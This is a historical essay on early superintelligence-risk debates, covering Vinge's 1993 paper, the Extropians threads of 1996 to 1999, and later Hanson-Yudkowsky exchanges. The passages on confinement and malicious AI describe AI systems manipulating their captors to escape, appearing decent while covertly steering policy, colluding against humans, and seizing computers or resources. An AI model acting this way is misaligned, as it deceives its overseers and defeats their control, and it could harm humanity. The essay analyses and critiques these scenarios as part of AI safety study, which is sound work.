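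The Extropians' magazine printed *Pigs in Cyberspace* in March 1993. Vinge wrote his paper on the Singularity for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on March 30 and 31 of that year.

### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways it might happen:

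- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
- People become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman themselves.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three of Vinge's four possible routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on faster hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising such advances for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

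Vinge accepted Good's idea that machines would design better machines, and explained the speed of this process by comparing it to evolution. Natural selection works only through trials in the real world, while people can imagine what would happen first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

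Vinge also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If they were right, hardware might be ten billion times too weak. Chips would become too complicated for people to design, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and progress would end after a golden age.

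### Why he thought it would be hard to avoid

Vinge argued that if the Singularity is possible, it will happen, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". His reason was that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

Cade had made a similar argument in 1966, but Vinge's is odd because if a superhuman machine can't be controlled, whoever builds it first gains nothing, so a frightened government would have no reason to race. His argument works better for the earlier steps, since each improvement is useful and apparently safe, and nobody knows which will be the last. He expected the last step to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

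This makes a ban difficult, but as with Cade's race, states might agree on limits if they could verify them. Vinge didn't discuss inspection, and how well it would work depends partly on how much equipment the research needs and how easy it is to hide.

### The confinement argument

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were dangerous, but he thought people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them, and by examining what they produced. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only a limited connection to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that, given a few years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

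At that ratio, one second for the captors is eleven and a half days for the prisoner, and a minute is nearly two years. Vinge guessed that such a prisoner would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner. It doesn't have to be any wiser than a person. Vinge called this kind of mind, which is merely fast, "weakly superhuman", and didn't expect speed alone to produce deeper insight. (A dog that thought very fast for a thousand years, he suggested, would still have only a dog's thoughts.)

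The prisoner's much greater speed is less of an advantage than it seems, because the captors still answer at their own pace. If they take ten minutes to reply, the prisoner experiences a wait of nineteen years. It has plenty of time to plan, but very few chances to learn how the captors react, which it needs to know to manipulate them. As with a message from space, the captors could also accept only what they can check, such as proofs.

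Vinge's best response comes from his discussion of rules, where he argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous kind. The same argument applies to confinement. A machine that may only supply proofs is worth much less than one that can advise on a war or run a company, and somebody will want the more useful version. It may be possible to confine one machine, but its builders would also have to resist the pressure to let it do more. Vinge's claim that confinement is impractical therefore holds mainly if people can't stop competing.

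Vinge also never explained why the machine would want to get out. He asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, and people in that position naturally want to leave. Good's story about the off switch has the same gap, and instrumental convergence would fill both.

### How bad it could be

Vinge thought a world of superhuman minds could be "pretty bad" for humanity. The human race might die out, but he thought that might not be the scariest possibility. He pointed to the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components of larger minds or as controllers inside machines. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite like people, except for a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today.

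Extinction requires only that powerful minds have no use for us. In Vinge's other scenario, they use minds like ours, which could be much worse than extinction if the minds being used can suffer. This risk remains even if the machines don't want our matter.

Vinge offered one hopeful principle, Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but couldn't find the source. When he asked for help online, people pointed him to work on "metalaw", rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. He admitted that the payoff was hard to explain and that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule. A mind with no superiors gains nothing by following it. Such a mind might follow it if it suspected that something stronger was watching or would arrive later, but that is a weak basis for humanity's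 safety.

### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge hoped for a better outcome from the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought it was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because people already have working minds and only need to add to them. It was also already happening, mostly unnoticed. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

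Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing programs that people guide as well as consult, and treating the internet as a joint human and machine mind. He saw direct connections to the brain as further off, but thought even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. This approach appealed to him because people would take part in the change. At best, humans would become their own successors, and "knowledge of our roots" would temper whatever injustice followed.

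Vinge did not propose cutting AI research. He had hoped to show that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer, but concluded that he couldn't. He wrote that IA might create "a rather sinister elite", and that because people evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human. This is a serious objection to assuming that a human starting point is safe. But we know that people can care about one another, and nobody knew how to build a machine that would.

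Vinge's last worry was that even the best outcome might not preserve the people who wanted it. He argued that a mind that never grows would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, so anyone who lives indefinitely must grow. He wondered what fellow-feeling the enormous later mind could have with the person it had once been. In Moravec's account, humans lose their humanity under economic pressure, whereas in Vinge's they lose it voluntarily, by getting what they asked for. Vinge still thought that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

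### The Extropians question Vinge, September 1998

Five years later Hanson tried to get the Extropians list to examine Vinge's claims closely. A selection of fifteen posts from the resulting discussion, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), is mostly about how fast change would come and whether anyone could understand it.

People often said that we could no more understand a superintelligence than an insect can understand us. Finney (1998) replied that insects cope with us rather well. A butterfly has a crude model of the world in which large animals are threats, and it is right to avoid us. Lice and cockroaches flourish alongside people without understanding what we say. So we might correctly predict some simple things about superhuman minds, perhaps from general principles of selection, even if we couldn't understand their thoughts.

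This is a good answer to the claim that we can predict nothing, but it offers little safety. A butterfly that can dodge a child with a net still can't predict that someone is about to drain the marsh. Insects also had many generations to adapt to people, and we see only the species that adapted.

Hanson asked why faster processors should mean faster progress. He noted that growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that more recently computers had become vastly faster without growth increasing much. Finney answered that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough to be what Vinge meant.

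Finney's reply is better than it may seem. If machines take over half the work of research and do it instantly, research goes only twice as fast, because people still do the other half. If machines do all of it, that limit disappears, so slow growth in the past is weak evidence about full automation. Even Hanson's more modest alternative was fast, since an economy that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty. Such growth might overwhelm laws and governments even if it were too slow for Vinge's Singularity.

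Yudkowsky argued most explicitly for an explosion. He had described Good's explosion in its pure form, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without hardware improving at a correspondingly faster rate, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate feedback, not as a technical argument. He added that he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had enough computing power and a Manhattan Project behind him. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce steady exponential growth, but not why the growth would become explosive.

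Vinge joined in on 16 September, through Hanson. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence looked achievable within a few more years of progress, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. Everything else was speculation, which he enjoyed. "If I were betting", he wrote, he would rank the possibilities in this order:

1. A very hard takeoff spread across many small networked processors.
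2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually become a single larger organism.

So the route he had hoped for in 1993 came behind both a very hard takeoff and nothing happening at all.

Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come when we get superhumans. Hanson thought Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen weren't part of the concept, and that Vinge wouldn't elaborate on them or defend them.

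The complaint is fair about the concept, which covers both a hard and a soft takeoff and so can't be used to predict whether there will be time to react. "Less understandable" is also hard to measure. The complaint is less fair to Vinge's 1993 paper, in which he gave a date and described what failure would look like. His argument about confinement was also specific enough to criticise, but none of the fifteen posts discusses it.

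A few days later Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to human beings and would not raise them to its level, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

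## The 1996 Extropians debate on one hostile AI

Porter's coin did not settle whether a superintelligence would leave people alone. The Extropians had argued about this two years earlier in a thread called "Thinking about the future...", which ran from late August to early September 1996. The main participants assumed that such minds were coming, but disagreed about whether people should rely for their safety on the machines' values, on law, or on other machines.

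David Musick opened the subject by writing that technology would eventually produce forms of life against which present ones would have little chance. He thought this was probably good, since it was survival of the fittest. Voss (1996), in *Controlling AI*, quoted him on 25 August and answered, "I'll die trying!" Peter Voss valued AI only insofar as it improved his own life and the lives of people dear to him. He wanted major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted everyone, so that people would know what purposes to give it. (Good had suggested in 1982 that the machine might come first and do the philosophy.)

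The next day Anders Sandberg doubted that people and machines would compete directly. He wrote that Earth would be hell for a machine adapted to space, because of its corrosive air and deep gravity well, and that such a machine could gather materials much more easily in the asteroid belt. He thought people and machines might live apart and trade.

More replied that there could still be a period when people and machines shared the same space. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive before really good robots, so the machines would run on the computer networks that people used for everything important. People would have some bargaining power while the machines needed them for physical work. But if the machines had no regard for human interests, they could exert "massive extortionary power". He concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values they built in. Sandberg had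 warned that morning that this would be difficult, because an AI flexible enough to be interesting would probably change its goals.

### Law and deterrence

Hanson argued that More attributed too much to values and too little to social institutions. The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, he wrote, but this has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. Similarly, liking short people isn't what keeps tall people from slaughtering them. Armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need one another. He saw little to fear from AIs that owned property, had allies among nations and companies, and were not slaves, except that one might do your job better than you and for less money.

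That evening Voss objected that institutions are themselves based on values. The objection doesn't refute Hanson, since a court can restrain a thief who has no respect for it. But somebody has to want the court to continue, and if machines became the most powerful members of society, the court's survival would depend on them.

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, asked Hanson on 27 August whether he meant that society largely determines how powerful agents behave. Hanson said no, he meant that legal and military deterrence prevents violence in many different situations and among agents with many different values. Three days later Bostrom asked whether this meant that the police would come for a malicious AI. Hanson agreed, and said that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it". If that threat was not enough, he said, people might also kill all its kin, which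 he called "an ancient idea".

Hanson's point about the variety of values is stronger than it sounds. If instrumental convergence holds, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to obey anyone who can credibly threaten to destroy it, so he didn't need to assume the machine would be kind or even selfish.

But deterrence works only if somebody can detect the offence and is still strong enough to punish it. Hanson's examples don't test this, because tall people are hardly more powerful than short ones. The Mexican example even counts against him, because the United States took about half of Mexico's territory in the war of 1846 to 1848, when it was much the stronger country. Hanson made a similar point in his later reply to Brin about aliens.

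### A malicious machine that looks decent

Bostrom discussed malicious AI on 3 September. He accepted that people could switch off a moderately clever AI that misbehaved in a laboratory. One running a banking system might cause great losses but could hardly destroy everyone. Transhumanists, however, were talking about a machine a million times faster than a human brain. Such a machine might appear to be "a perfectly decent machine" while changing attitudes and policies through suggestions that each seemed reasonable.

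Bostrom thought the machine could do more this way if much of psychology and sociology remained to be discovered. It would look for regularities that were obvious to it but seemed like coincidences to people. It could also do more if society was already close to disaster. A medical experiment might happen to produce a deadly virus, or a small incident might lead to escalating hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that if the world had only one full-blown superintelligence and it were malicious, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

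Bostrom also noted that society is partly chaotic, so small disturbances often have large and unexpected effects. This makes a disaster easier to cause but harder to control. A machine that wanted people dead and didn't mind dying with them would only need to cause a disaster, not control it. If it wanted to survive, it would have to choose a disaster that left its power supply working.

Hanson conceded the main claim a few hours later. "Sure," he wrote, if one mean superintelligence were far ahead of everybody else, "we would be at its mercy." He added that the same would be true of one person with any vastly superior technology. But he thought no AI would realistically be too far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other."

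On 30 August Hanson had described people hunting down the AI, but now he gave that job to other AIs. The change deals with the million-fold difference in speed, but it also means that people are safe only if the AIs doing the policing care what happens to them. An AI has an obvious reason to stop a rival from attacking it, but a much less obvious reason to stop the rival from attacking people. Hanson's best answer would be that people and AIs share one system of property, so an AI that let others rob people would make its own property less secure. That is plausible while people are important members of the system, but if they own and contribute little, the AIs could change the rules to exclude them without threatening one another.

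### Destruction as a side effect

Dan Clemmensen thought Bostrom was far too cautious. He wrote the same day that a superintelligence could quickly make itself more intelligent by adding computing capacity, and that it could destroy humanity within weeks if it wanted to. He added that even without malice, an AI was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect" unless it had the active preservation of humanity as a goal.

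Clemmensen had explained why on 30 August. The day before, someone had asked what AIs would want to destroy people *for*, and had suggested "Comparatively aesthetic messiness?" Clemmensen answered that a superintelligence might not want to destroy anyone. He expected the first one to want more intelligence, because its creators would probably have built it for that purpose. He thought that even if people could build many kinds of superintelligence, only this kind mattered, because each gain in intelligence would help it make the next.

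At first the AI would need people. It could get credit card numbers and bank accounts through the internet and hire workers by letter or telephone. Within days or weeks, it would have designed and built tools that could replace them. It might then decide to compute faster by gathering all the mass in the Solar System, including the Sun, and converting it into computing units. He wrote that this was "likely to be unhealthy for the humans."

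Moravec had already described minds driven by competition to use matter efficiently for computing. Clemmensen's machine has no competitors, and it takes the Sun because more computing serves its goal. People die because they happen to live nearby. Law and deterrence can't help, because by then nobody is left to enforce them.

In *Thinking about the future*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) agreed that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation if that were its main project. But he thought it would have many other projects, and that cooperating with people would help with most of them. A basic wish to destroy humanity would therefore soon lose out to its other goals, just as most people's bloodlust loses out to their desire for sex, money and power that others willingly give them. He suspected that greater intelligence would strengthen this effect. "Perhaps I'm being an ostrich about this," he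 wrote, and asked for solid counterarguments.

Clemmensen replied on 4 September that he could think of many goals that a superintelligence would serve best by maximizing its computing capacity. A machine with any of these goals might convert all available resources to that use and wipe out humanity as "a trivial side effect". Forste had explained why a machine might abandon a wish to kill people, but Clemmensen's machine could kill them without ever having wished to. Having many projects makes this problem worse, because each project needs resources. The projects give the machine a reason to spare people only as long as people are more useful to it than whatever it could make from the matter and energy they depend on.

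Forste also argued that people would be useful to a superintelligence. He told Clemmensen to study the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that only market prices can bring it together. Forste reasoned that a superintelligence by itself could only compute. To act on the world, it could either build its own sensors and limbs or trade with five billion people who already had them and knew their local conditions.

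Clemmensen replied that people would be useful only briefly. To work through them, the machine would need contracts and managers, and he expected it to find something more efficient within weeks, once it had solved the remaining problems of nanotechnology. Hayek's argument gives a machine a reason to trade while it depends on a human economy, but much less reason to maintain that economy once it can do without it, because most of what people know is about serving other people.

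The weaker part of Clemmensen's case is the word "maximal". A machine with a modest goal, such as designing a better aircraft, could finish its work with far less than the Sun. The argument works only if more computing always serves the goal a little better, or if the machine is never certain that it has done enough. He also assumed great speed throughout, and expected a superintelligence within a decade, probably as a collaboration between a person and a computer that would improve itself by using the internet, but none had appeared by 2006.

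Clemmensen still hoped the machine would develop a morality that included preserving people, or preferably uplifting them, and he wanted to know how transhumanists could help. But he admitted that he couldn't justify this hope by showing that people would be useful. He was relying on the machine to discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity".

By November, even Musick sounded less cheerful about survival of the fittest. In *Transforming Ourselves*, he saw a great possibility that more advanced forms of life would destroy humans to use their matter and energy. "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect," he wrote.

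### How far ahead the first AI would be

Bostrom answered Hanson on 4 September. Most of their disagreement comes down to three claims:

| Claim | Hanson | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious superintelligence far ahead of everyone else could destroy humanity | Yes | Yes |
| The first superintelligence will be far ahead | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| If it is not far ahead, other AIs will restrain it | Yes | Doubtful |

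Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI might gain the lead by radically improving its own design and setting off an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. It might also be the first to use nanotechnology efficiently. If nanotechnology was as powerful as Drexler thought, access to one laboratory would be enough, and the contest would be "over before anyone except the AI had realised it had begun."

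Neither man put numbers on this, but an invented example shows their disagreement. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one behind the other. The leader's advantage depends on the length of the delay and how quickly ability doubles.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage if the rival is six months behind | Leader's advantage if the rival is one week behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 19% | Less than 1% |
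| Six months | Twice the ability | 3% |
| Month | 64 times the ability | 17% |
| Week | 67 million times the ability | Twice the ability |

A rival six months behind the leader can still police it effectively if ability doubles every two years, but is far too weak to do so if ability doubles every week, even when progress is smooth. Hanson's argument therefore depended on either fairly slow growth or rivals who could copy the leader very quickly, while Bostrom's depended on fast growth and a leader who could keep its methods secret for a while.

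Bostrom also argued that a bad first AI could be dangerous even without a large lead. In a slower scenario, people would use the first AI's discoveries to build others, but these would in effect be its offspring and might inherit its values. If the first was bad, it could influence later designs so that all the machines tacitly agreed on "finally getting rid of the human pest." An unsigned post of 27 August, *controlling AI* (1996), had drawn the opposite conclusion from inheritance, arguing that if people designed the first AIs to cherish humans, those AIs would want their successors to do the same. Both arguments could be right, in which case much depends on the first design.

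Bostrom then listed three ways the first AI might turn out bad. Its makers might misprogram it by accident. A bad group might build it for military or commercial purposes. Or there might be moral convergence, and sufficiently intelligent beings might simply see that annihilating humans was for the best. "In this case we should perhaps let it happen?" he asked. (Yudkowsky at first found moral convergence reassuring.)

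He claimed that even if the first AI had little influence on the others, policing would fail against a bad group's AI, and would also fail if moral convergence were true. He reasoned that the bad group's success would make it more powerful, so its values would probably go into later AIs. But this assumes that one group gets far enough ahead to set the standard for everybody. If America and Russia each built an AI at about the same time, their values would differ and each could watch the other. So the bad group case also depends on the size of a lead, here the lead of one group of people over others.

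The argument from moral convergence doesn't depend on anyone having a lead, because every AI would reach the same verdict. But it needs a reason why minds with different histories would end up with the same values. A few days later Hanson raised this problem with Clemmensen, who had suggested that superintelligences around different stars might all decide that interstellar travel was uneconomical. Hanson said that Clemmensen needed a plausible process that would make their preferences converge. Bostrom suggested that values might be objective, but that claim would also need a defence.

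An accident is the most troubling case if engineers copy a successful design without noticing its flaw. Hanson could reply that machines with the same flaw might not be allies. Two AIs that each wanted to maximise their own computing power would be rivals, and might well restrain each other. But they could do that by dividing the Solar System between them, which wouldn't help humans.

### Whether a machine could improve itself usefully

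Hanson pressed Clemmensen on the question of speed in another thread on 22 September. In a passage that Clemmensen quotes, Hanson pointed out that people, companies and nations can all change themselves rapidly, but that *useful* rapid change is much harder. He saw no argument that a superintelligence would find it easier. Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence, unlike people and companies, could understand and reprogram itself.

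Hanson asked why the AI would understand itself better than we understand ourselves, and why that understanding would help it improve much even if it did. Clemmensen answered that nobody understands the basics of human thought, but people understand how computers work and already design better ones, so a machine could do the same for itself.

This answer is mistaken because understanding a computer is different from understanding the mind that runs on it. Engineers can know everything about a processor without understanding why a large neural network running on it produces a particular output, as Good had partly noticed in 1962. Such a superintelligence might find its own reasoning almost as obscure as we find ours. But it would have other advantages over a person, such as being able to buy more hardware, copy itself, change one copy and test whether the change helped. These advantages would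 speed up its research even if it never fully understood itself, though they don't show that its improvement would be explosive.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Hanson had a longer version of the same argument with Yudkowsky, on the blog they shared, in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.)

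Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had more foresight than almost anyone and a skilled team, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

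Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the system, the brain, unchanged. Natural selection made brains, and brains made science, but science has hardly changed the brain's structure, even as other improvements have accumulated. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would have no such fixed part. If it were too weak, it would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its brain. Above some threshold, each improvement would make it better at finding others, and its abilities would grow rapidly.

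This was close to Clemmensen's position in 1996, and it faced the same difficulty, because each improvement might take much more work than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and didn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. That is relevant evidence, but it covers only the steps up to human intelligence, and nobody has a way to measure their size. He admitted that the argument was still "mere analogic reasoning".

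The debate made more progress on what would determine the size of a lead. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors buy from one another, use common standards or can find out what the leader is doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks of information, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

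Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added some. Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values would be less likely to share their work, especially if they thought the winner would take everything. An AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet could also defend them against other AIs. In the invented example above, secrecy keeps the rival six months behind, and leaks bring it to within a week. Even if a project's ability doubled only once a month, the rate of economic growth that Yudkowsky was arguing against, the project would be 64 times as capable as a rival six months behind.

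Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's use of the word "friendliness". Hanson had treated one competitor's dominance as the danger, but Yudkowsky said that a mind could be more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson and More had divided in the same way in August 1996. Relying on a balance of power for safety means keeping the leader's advantage small, while relying on values means making sure the leader has good ones.

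Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, distrusted the plan to rely on values because it requires either that every team agree to use good values or that the first successful team use them and then stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and was wary of the power it would require. He called it "value totalitarianism", though he admitted it belonged among the options. His objection holds even if the plan would work, because a team strong enough to stop every rival would be as unaccountable as the AI that Bostrom feared.

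### Hanson's view in 2019

Hanson had changed his mind very little by his September 2019 interview, which AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He accepted that if AI might arrive suddenly, in one place and beyond anyone's influence, people would have to prepare early because they couldn't know when it was coming. He had never given this scenario zero probability, but he thought many people overestimated how likely it was.

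His main reason was that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many small advances and only a little from big ones. He cited the speed and efficiency of locomotives since about 1800, and the spread of citations among academic papers, which is much the same in every field. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and compared early work on its dangers to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war.

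He said this three years before ChatGPT, and a century looks much less plausible now. But his evidence about lumps doesn't depend on that estimate, and it is a good reason to doubt that one secret insight will turn an ordinary program into a superintelligence overnight. However, smooth progress keeps rivals close only if it is slow or they can copy one another quickly. Records of locomotives and citations also can't show how fast AIs would improve once they were doing most of the research themselves.

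Hanson had also recently debated the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Hanson thought Christiano was warning of an agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests instead of their own. He replied that research on such problems doesn't find them worse when the agent is smarter. (Christiano answered that he hadn't meant an agency problem, which baffled Hanson.) But the agents in that research are people, whose employers can usually dismiss or sue them. Like Hanson's tall people in 1996, they are not powerful enough to show what would happen if nobody could dismiss or sue the agent.

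## The 1999 Extropians debate on whether superintelligences would take our resources

In 1996 Clemmensen argued that a superintelligence might kill everyone while gathering matter for something else. In March 1999 Billy Brown told the Extropians list that he couldn't see such a mind caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not. He argued that if a superintelligence was better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", we could all be dead unless people had made sure it was ethical.

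Brown replied that moving matter around is too slow for a superintelligence. He imagined a mind running 10¹² times as fast as a human one, so that three days would feel like about eight billion years. It would turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer, move in, and then leave for some artificial reality or for a place with exotic physics, such as the surface of a neutron star. But the nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light years away, so the journey would take centuries, far longer than the days the mind was unwilling to spend on Earth's matter. It could also set machines to work here while it thought about something else.

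By November Brown was arguing almost the reverse, that advanced civilisations would use every scrap of matter they could reach.

### One more computer among 200 billion

The November argument grew out of "Invitation to ETI", a website that asked any alien probe that had already reached Earth to make contact through the web. Allen Tough described it in *The Internet as a Gateway to ETI*. Eighty scientists and artists issued the invitation, and Tough listed Bradbury among them. Brown thought it about as promising as "striking up a conversation with the nearest wall". He asked why aliens close enough to read it had left the place alone. He wrote on 2 November that if primitive intelligent life has value, it is immoral to let it die while it struggles towards understanding, and if it has none, "why not convert the solar system into something that does?"

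Bradbury answered the same day that the aliens would gain almost nothing by taking our resources. He suspected that the galaxy already contained some 200 billion M-Brains, because astronomers had estimated that about that many unseen objects were bending the light of stars behind them. He calculated that one more computer would add only about 1 part in 10¹¹ to what the aliens had, though one in 200 billion is half that. He also argued that a young species, if left alone, might develop something the aliens had never thought of.

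On these figures, even weak curiosity would be reason enough for the aliens to leave us alone. Suppose that a discovery by humans would improve everything the aliens do by 1%. Leaving us alone is then the better bet if the chance of such a discovery is above one in a billion.

Brown pointed out another option besides destroying us or leaving us alone. A superintelligence could convert the Solar System into a computer and simulate the evolution of life and ideas there, which would give it results much sooner. Bradbury agreed ("No argument"), provided the simulation was detailed enough. Hanson (1999), in *Bradbury's Many Hypotheses*, doubted that Powers would care much about watching lowly creatures evolve. He thought that if we knew little of value to them, they would mostly want contact in order to take over the resources we occupy. He could imagine demand for perhaps a dozen "zoos" in a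 galaxy, but not many more. If a superintelligence would gain very little from its 200-billionth computer, it would also gain very little from a thousandth zoo.

Bradbury's fraction also applies only to a superintelligence that already has a galaxy. One built on Earth would start with a single planet, and its second computer might double its computing power.

### Whether competition would force them to use everything

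On 3 November Brown gave a reason that didn't depend on what any particular civilisation wanted. Like Hanson in September, he expected races that expand to outcompete those that don't. He added that a civilisation that converts all available matter into useful things has a strong economic or military advantage over one that doesn't. If he was right, even aliens who liked wilderness might have to give it up or lose to aliens who didn't.

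Bradbury replied that there can be no competition without contact. Europeans and native Americans did not compete in 1300, he wrote, because they could not reach one another. The example weakens his argument, because Europeans did reach the Americas about two centuries later, with disastrous results for the people living there.

He had a better argument from physics. A computer has to get rid of its heat, and a cooler one needs much bigger radiators: at half the temperature, it needs sixteen times the area. Signals between stars take years, so a mind spread across two stars would spend most of its time waiting for itself. For these reasons he thought that advanced minds would want to get smaller, not bigger. Bradbury compared further expansion to eating "the last tiny crumb of food on your plate", which people generally leave once they have had enough. (Somebody still washes the plate.)

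Brown (1999), in *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, answered that most hard problems can be split among computers that rarely need to communicate, and that a civilisation would have more than one thing to think about, including mathematics, art, trade and war. Hanson similarly objected that Bradbury had simply assumed that superintelligences want little except answers to questions that need closely linked computers.

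The delays Bradbury described might keep aliens at home, but they don't protect us from a superintelligence that starts here. Earth is only eight light minutes from the Sun, well inside the kind of M-Brain he had in mind. Bradbury (1999) wrote that M-Brains consume a star's entire power output and all the useful construction material around it. If expansion to other stars is pointless, an M-Brain built here has even more reason to use everything nearby.

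The Australian writer Damien Broderick thought Brown had undermined his own case by saying that technology makes societies more diverse. If it does, Broderick argued, nobody could know where economic pressure would lead those societies. He wrote that people can already strip-mine and pollute without restraint but mostly don't, and that they resist the temptation better as they become more advanced. A superintelligence need not be Homer Simpson "faced by a Donut the size of a galaxy". He allowed that such restraint might be a sentimental luxury, in which case superintelligences would recycle the Mona Lisa for parts.

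Diversity doesn't help Broderick's argument much, because a single exception is again enough. His comparison also fits machines less well than people. People protect rivers and forests partly because they drink the water and enjoy the view, and a machine may do neither.

A week later, Hanson (1999), in *Are We Homer to the Galactic Donut?*, separated the question of when to use a resource from the question of what to use it for. On timing, he argued that every competitive environment has its own discount rate for weighing future gains against present ones, and that anyone who discounts the future more or less than this falls behind. Suppose a forest grows in value by 3% a year. If rivals earn 2% on their other investments, it pays to leave the trees standing, but if they earn 5%, it pays to cut them down and invest the money. Some of the restraint that Broderick admired may therefore be good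 investment.

On the second question, Hanson argued that people who put resources to uncompetitive uses also fall behind, whether they spare things out of sentiment or are too aggressive. He saw little reason to think the overall trend favoured either side. But he thought 2,000 years would give competition plenty of time to remake the Solar System. If civilisation lasted, he expected very little useful matter to remain untouched, except perhaps inside the planets and the Sun. Parks would survive only if they were also very useful in other ways, and if energy was valuable, hardly any sunlight would escape into space.

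People might still survive by owning the useful artifacts, as they might in Moravec's market. But a world of people who are not very useful and take up a lot of matter looks much like one of the parks Hanson thought were doomed.

### Powers that fear one another

Another thread that month raised a defensive motive for Powers to use everything. Michael Wiik (1999), in *question: receiving messages from powers*, asked how a Power could safely answer a distress call that might be bait from a stronger, crueller Power. A visiting Power could not rule out that the Earth's core was full of weapons for catching Powers. Five days later Wiik suggested that this fear might explain why nobody has contacted us. Yudkowsky was less worried because he thought defence might be easier than attack under the ultimate laws of physics.

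Brown thought the answer depended on whether technology keeps improving. If it does, two Powers that meet will almost never be evenly matched, and the weaker can neither fight nor run. If progress stops, they will all have comparable technology, and the outcome of a war will depend mainly on who has more resources, so combative Powers would have to mobilise all the mass around them for defence.

In that second case, a Power might take Earth apart out of fear of somebody else, even if it had no other use for the material. If Yudkowsky was right about defence, it could stop long before taking Earth apart. Bradbury also expected defence to need little, because destroying something the size of a solar system from another star would be so hard. Hanson fairly called this "complete speculation", but Brown's war is equally speculative.

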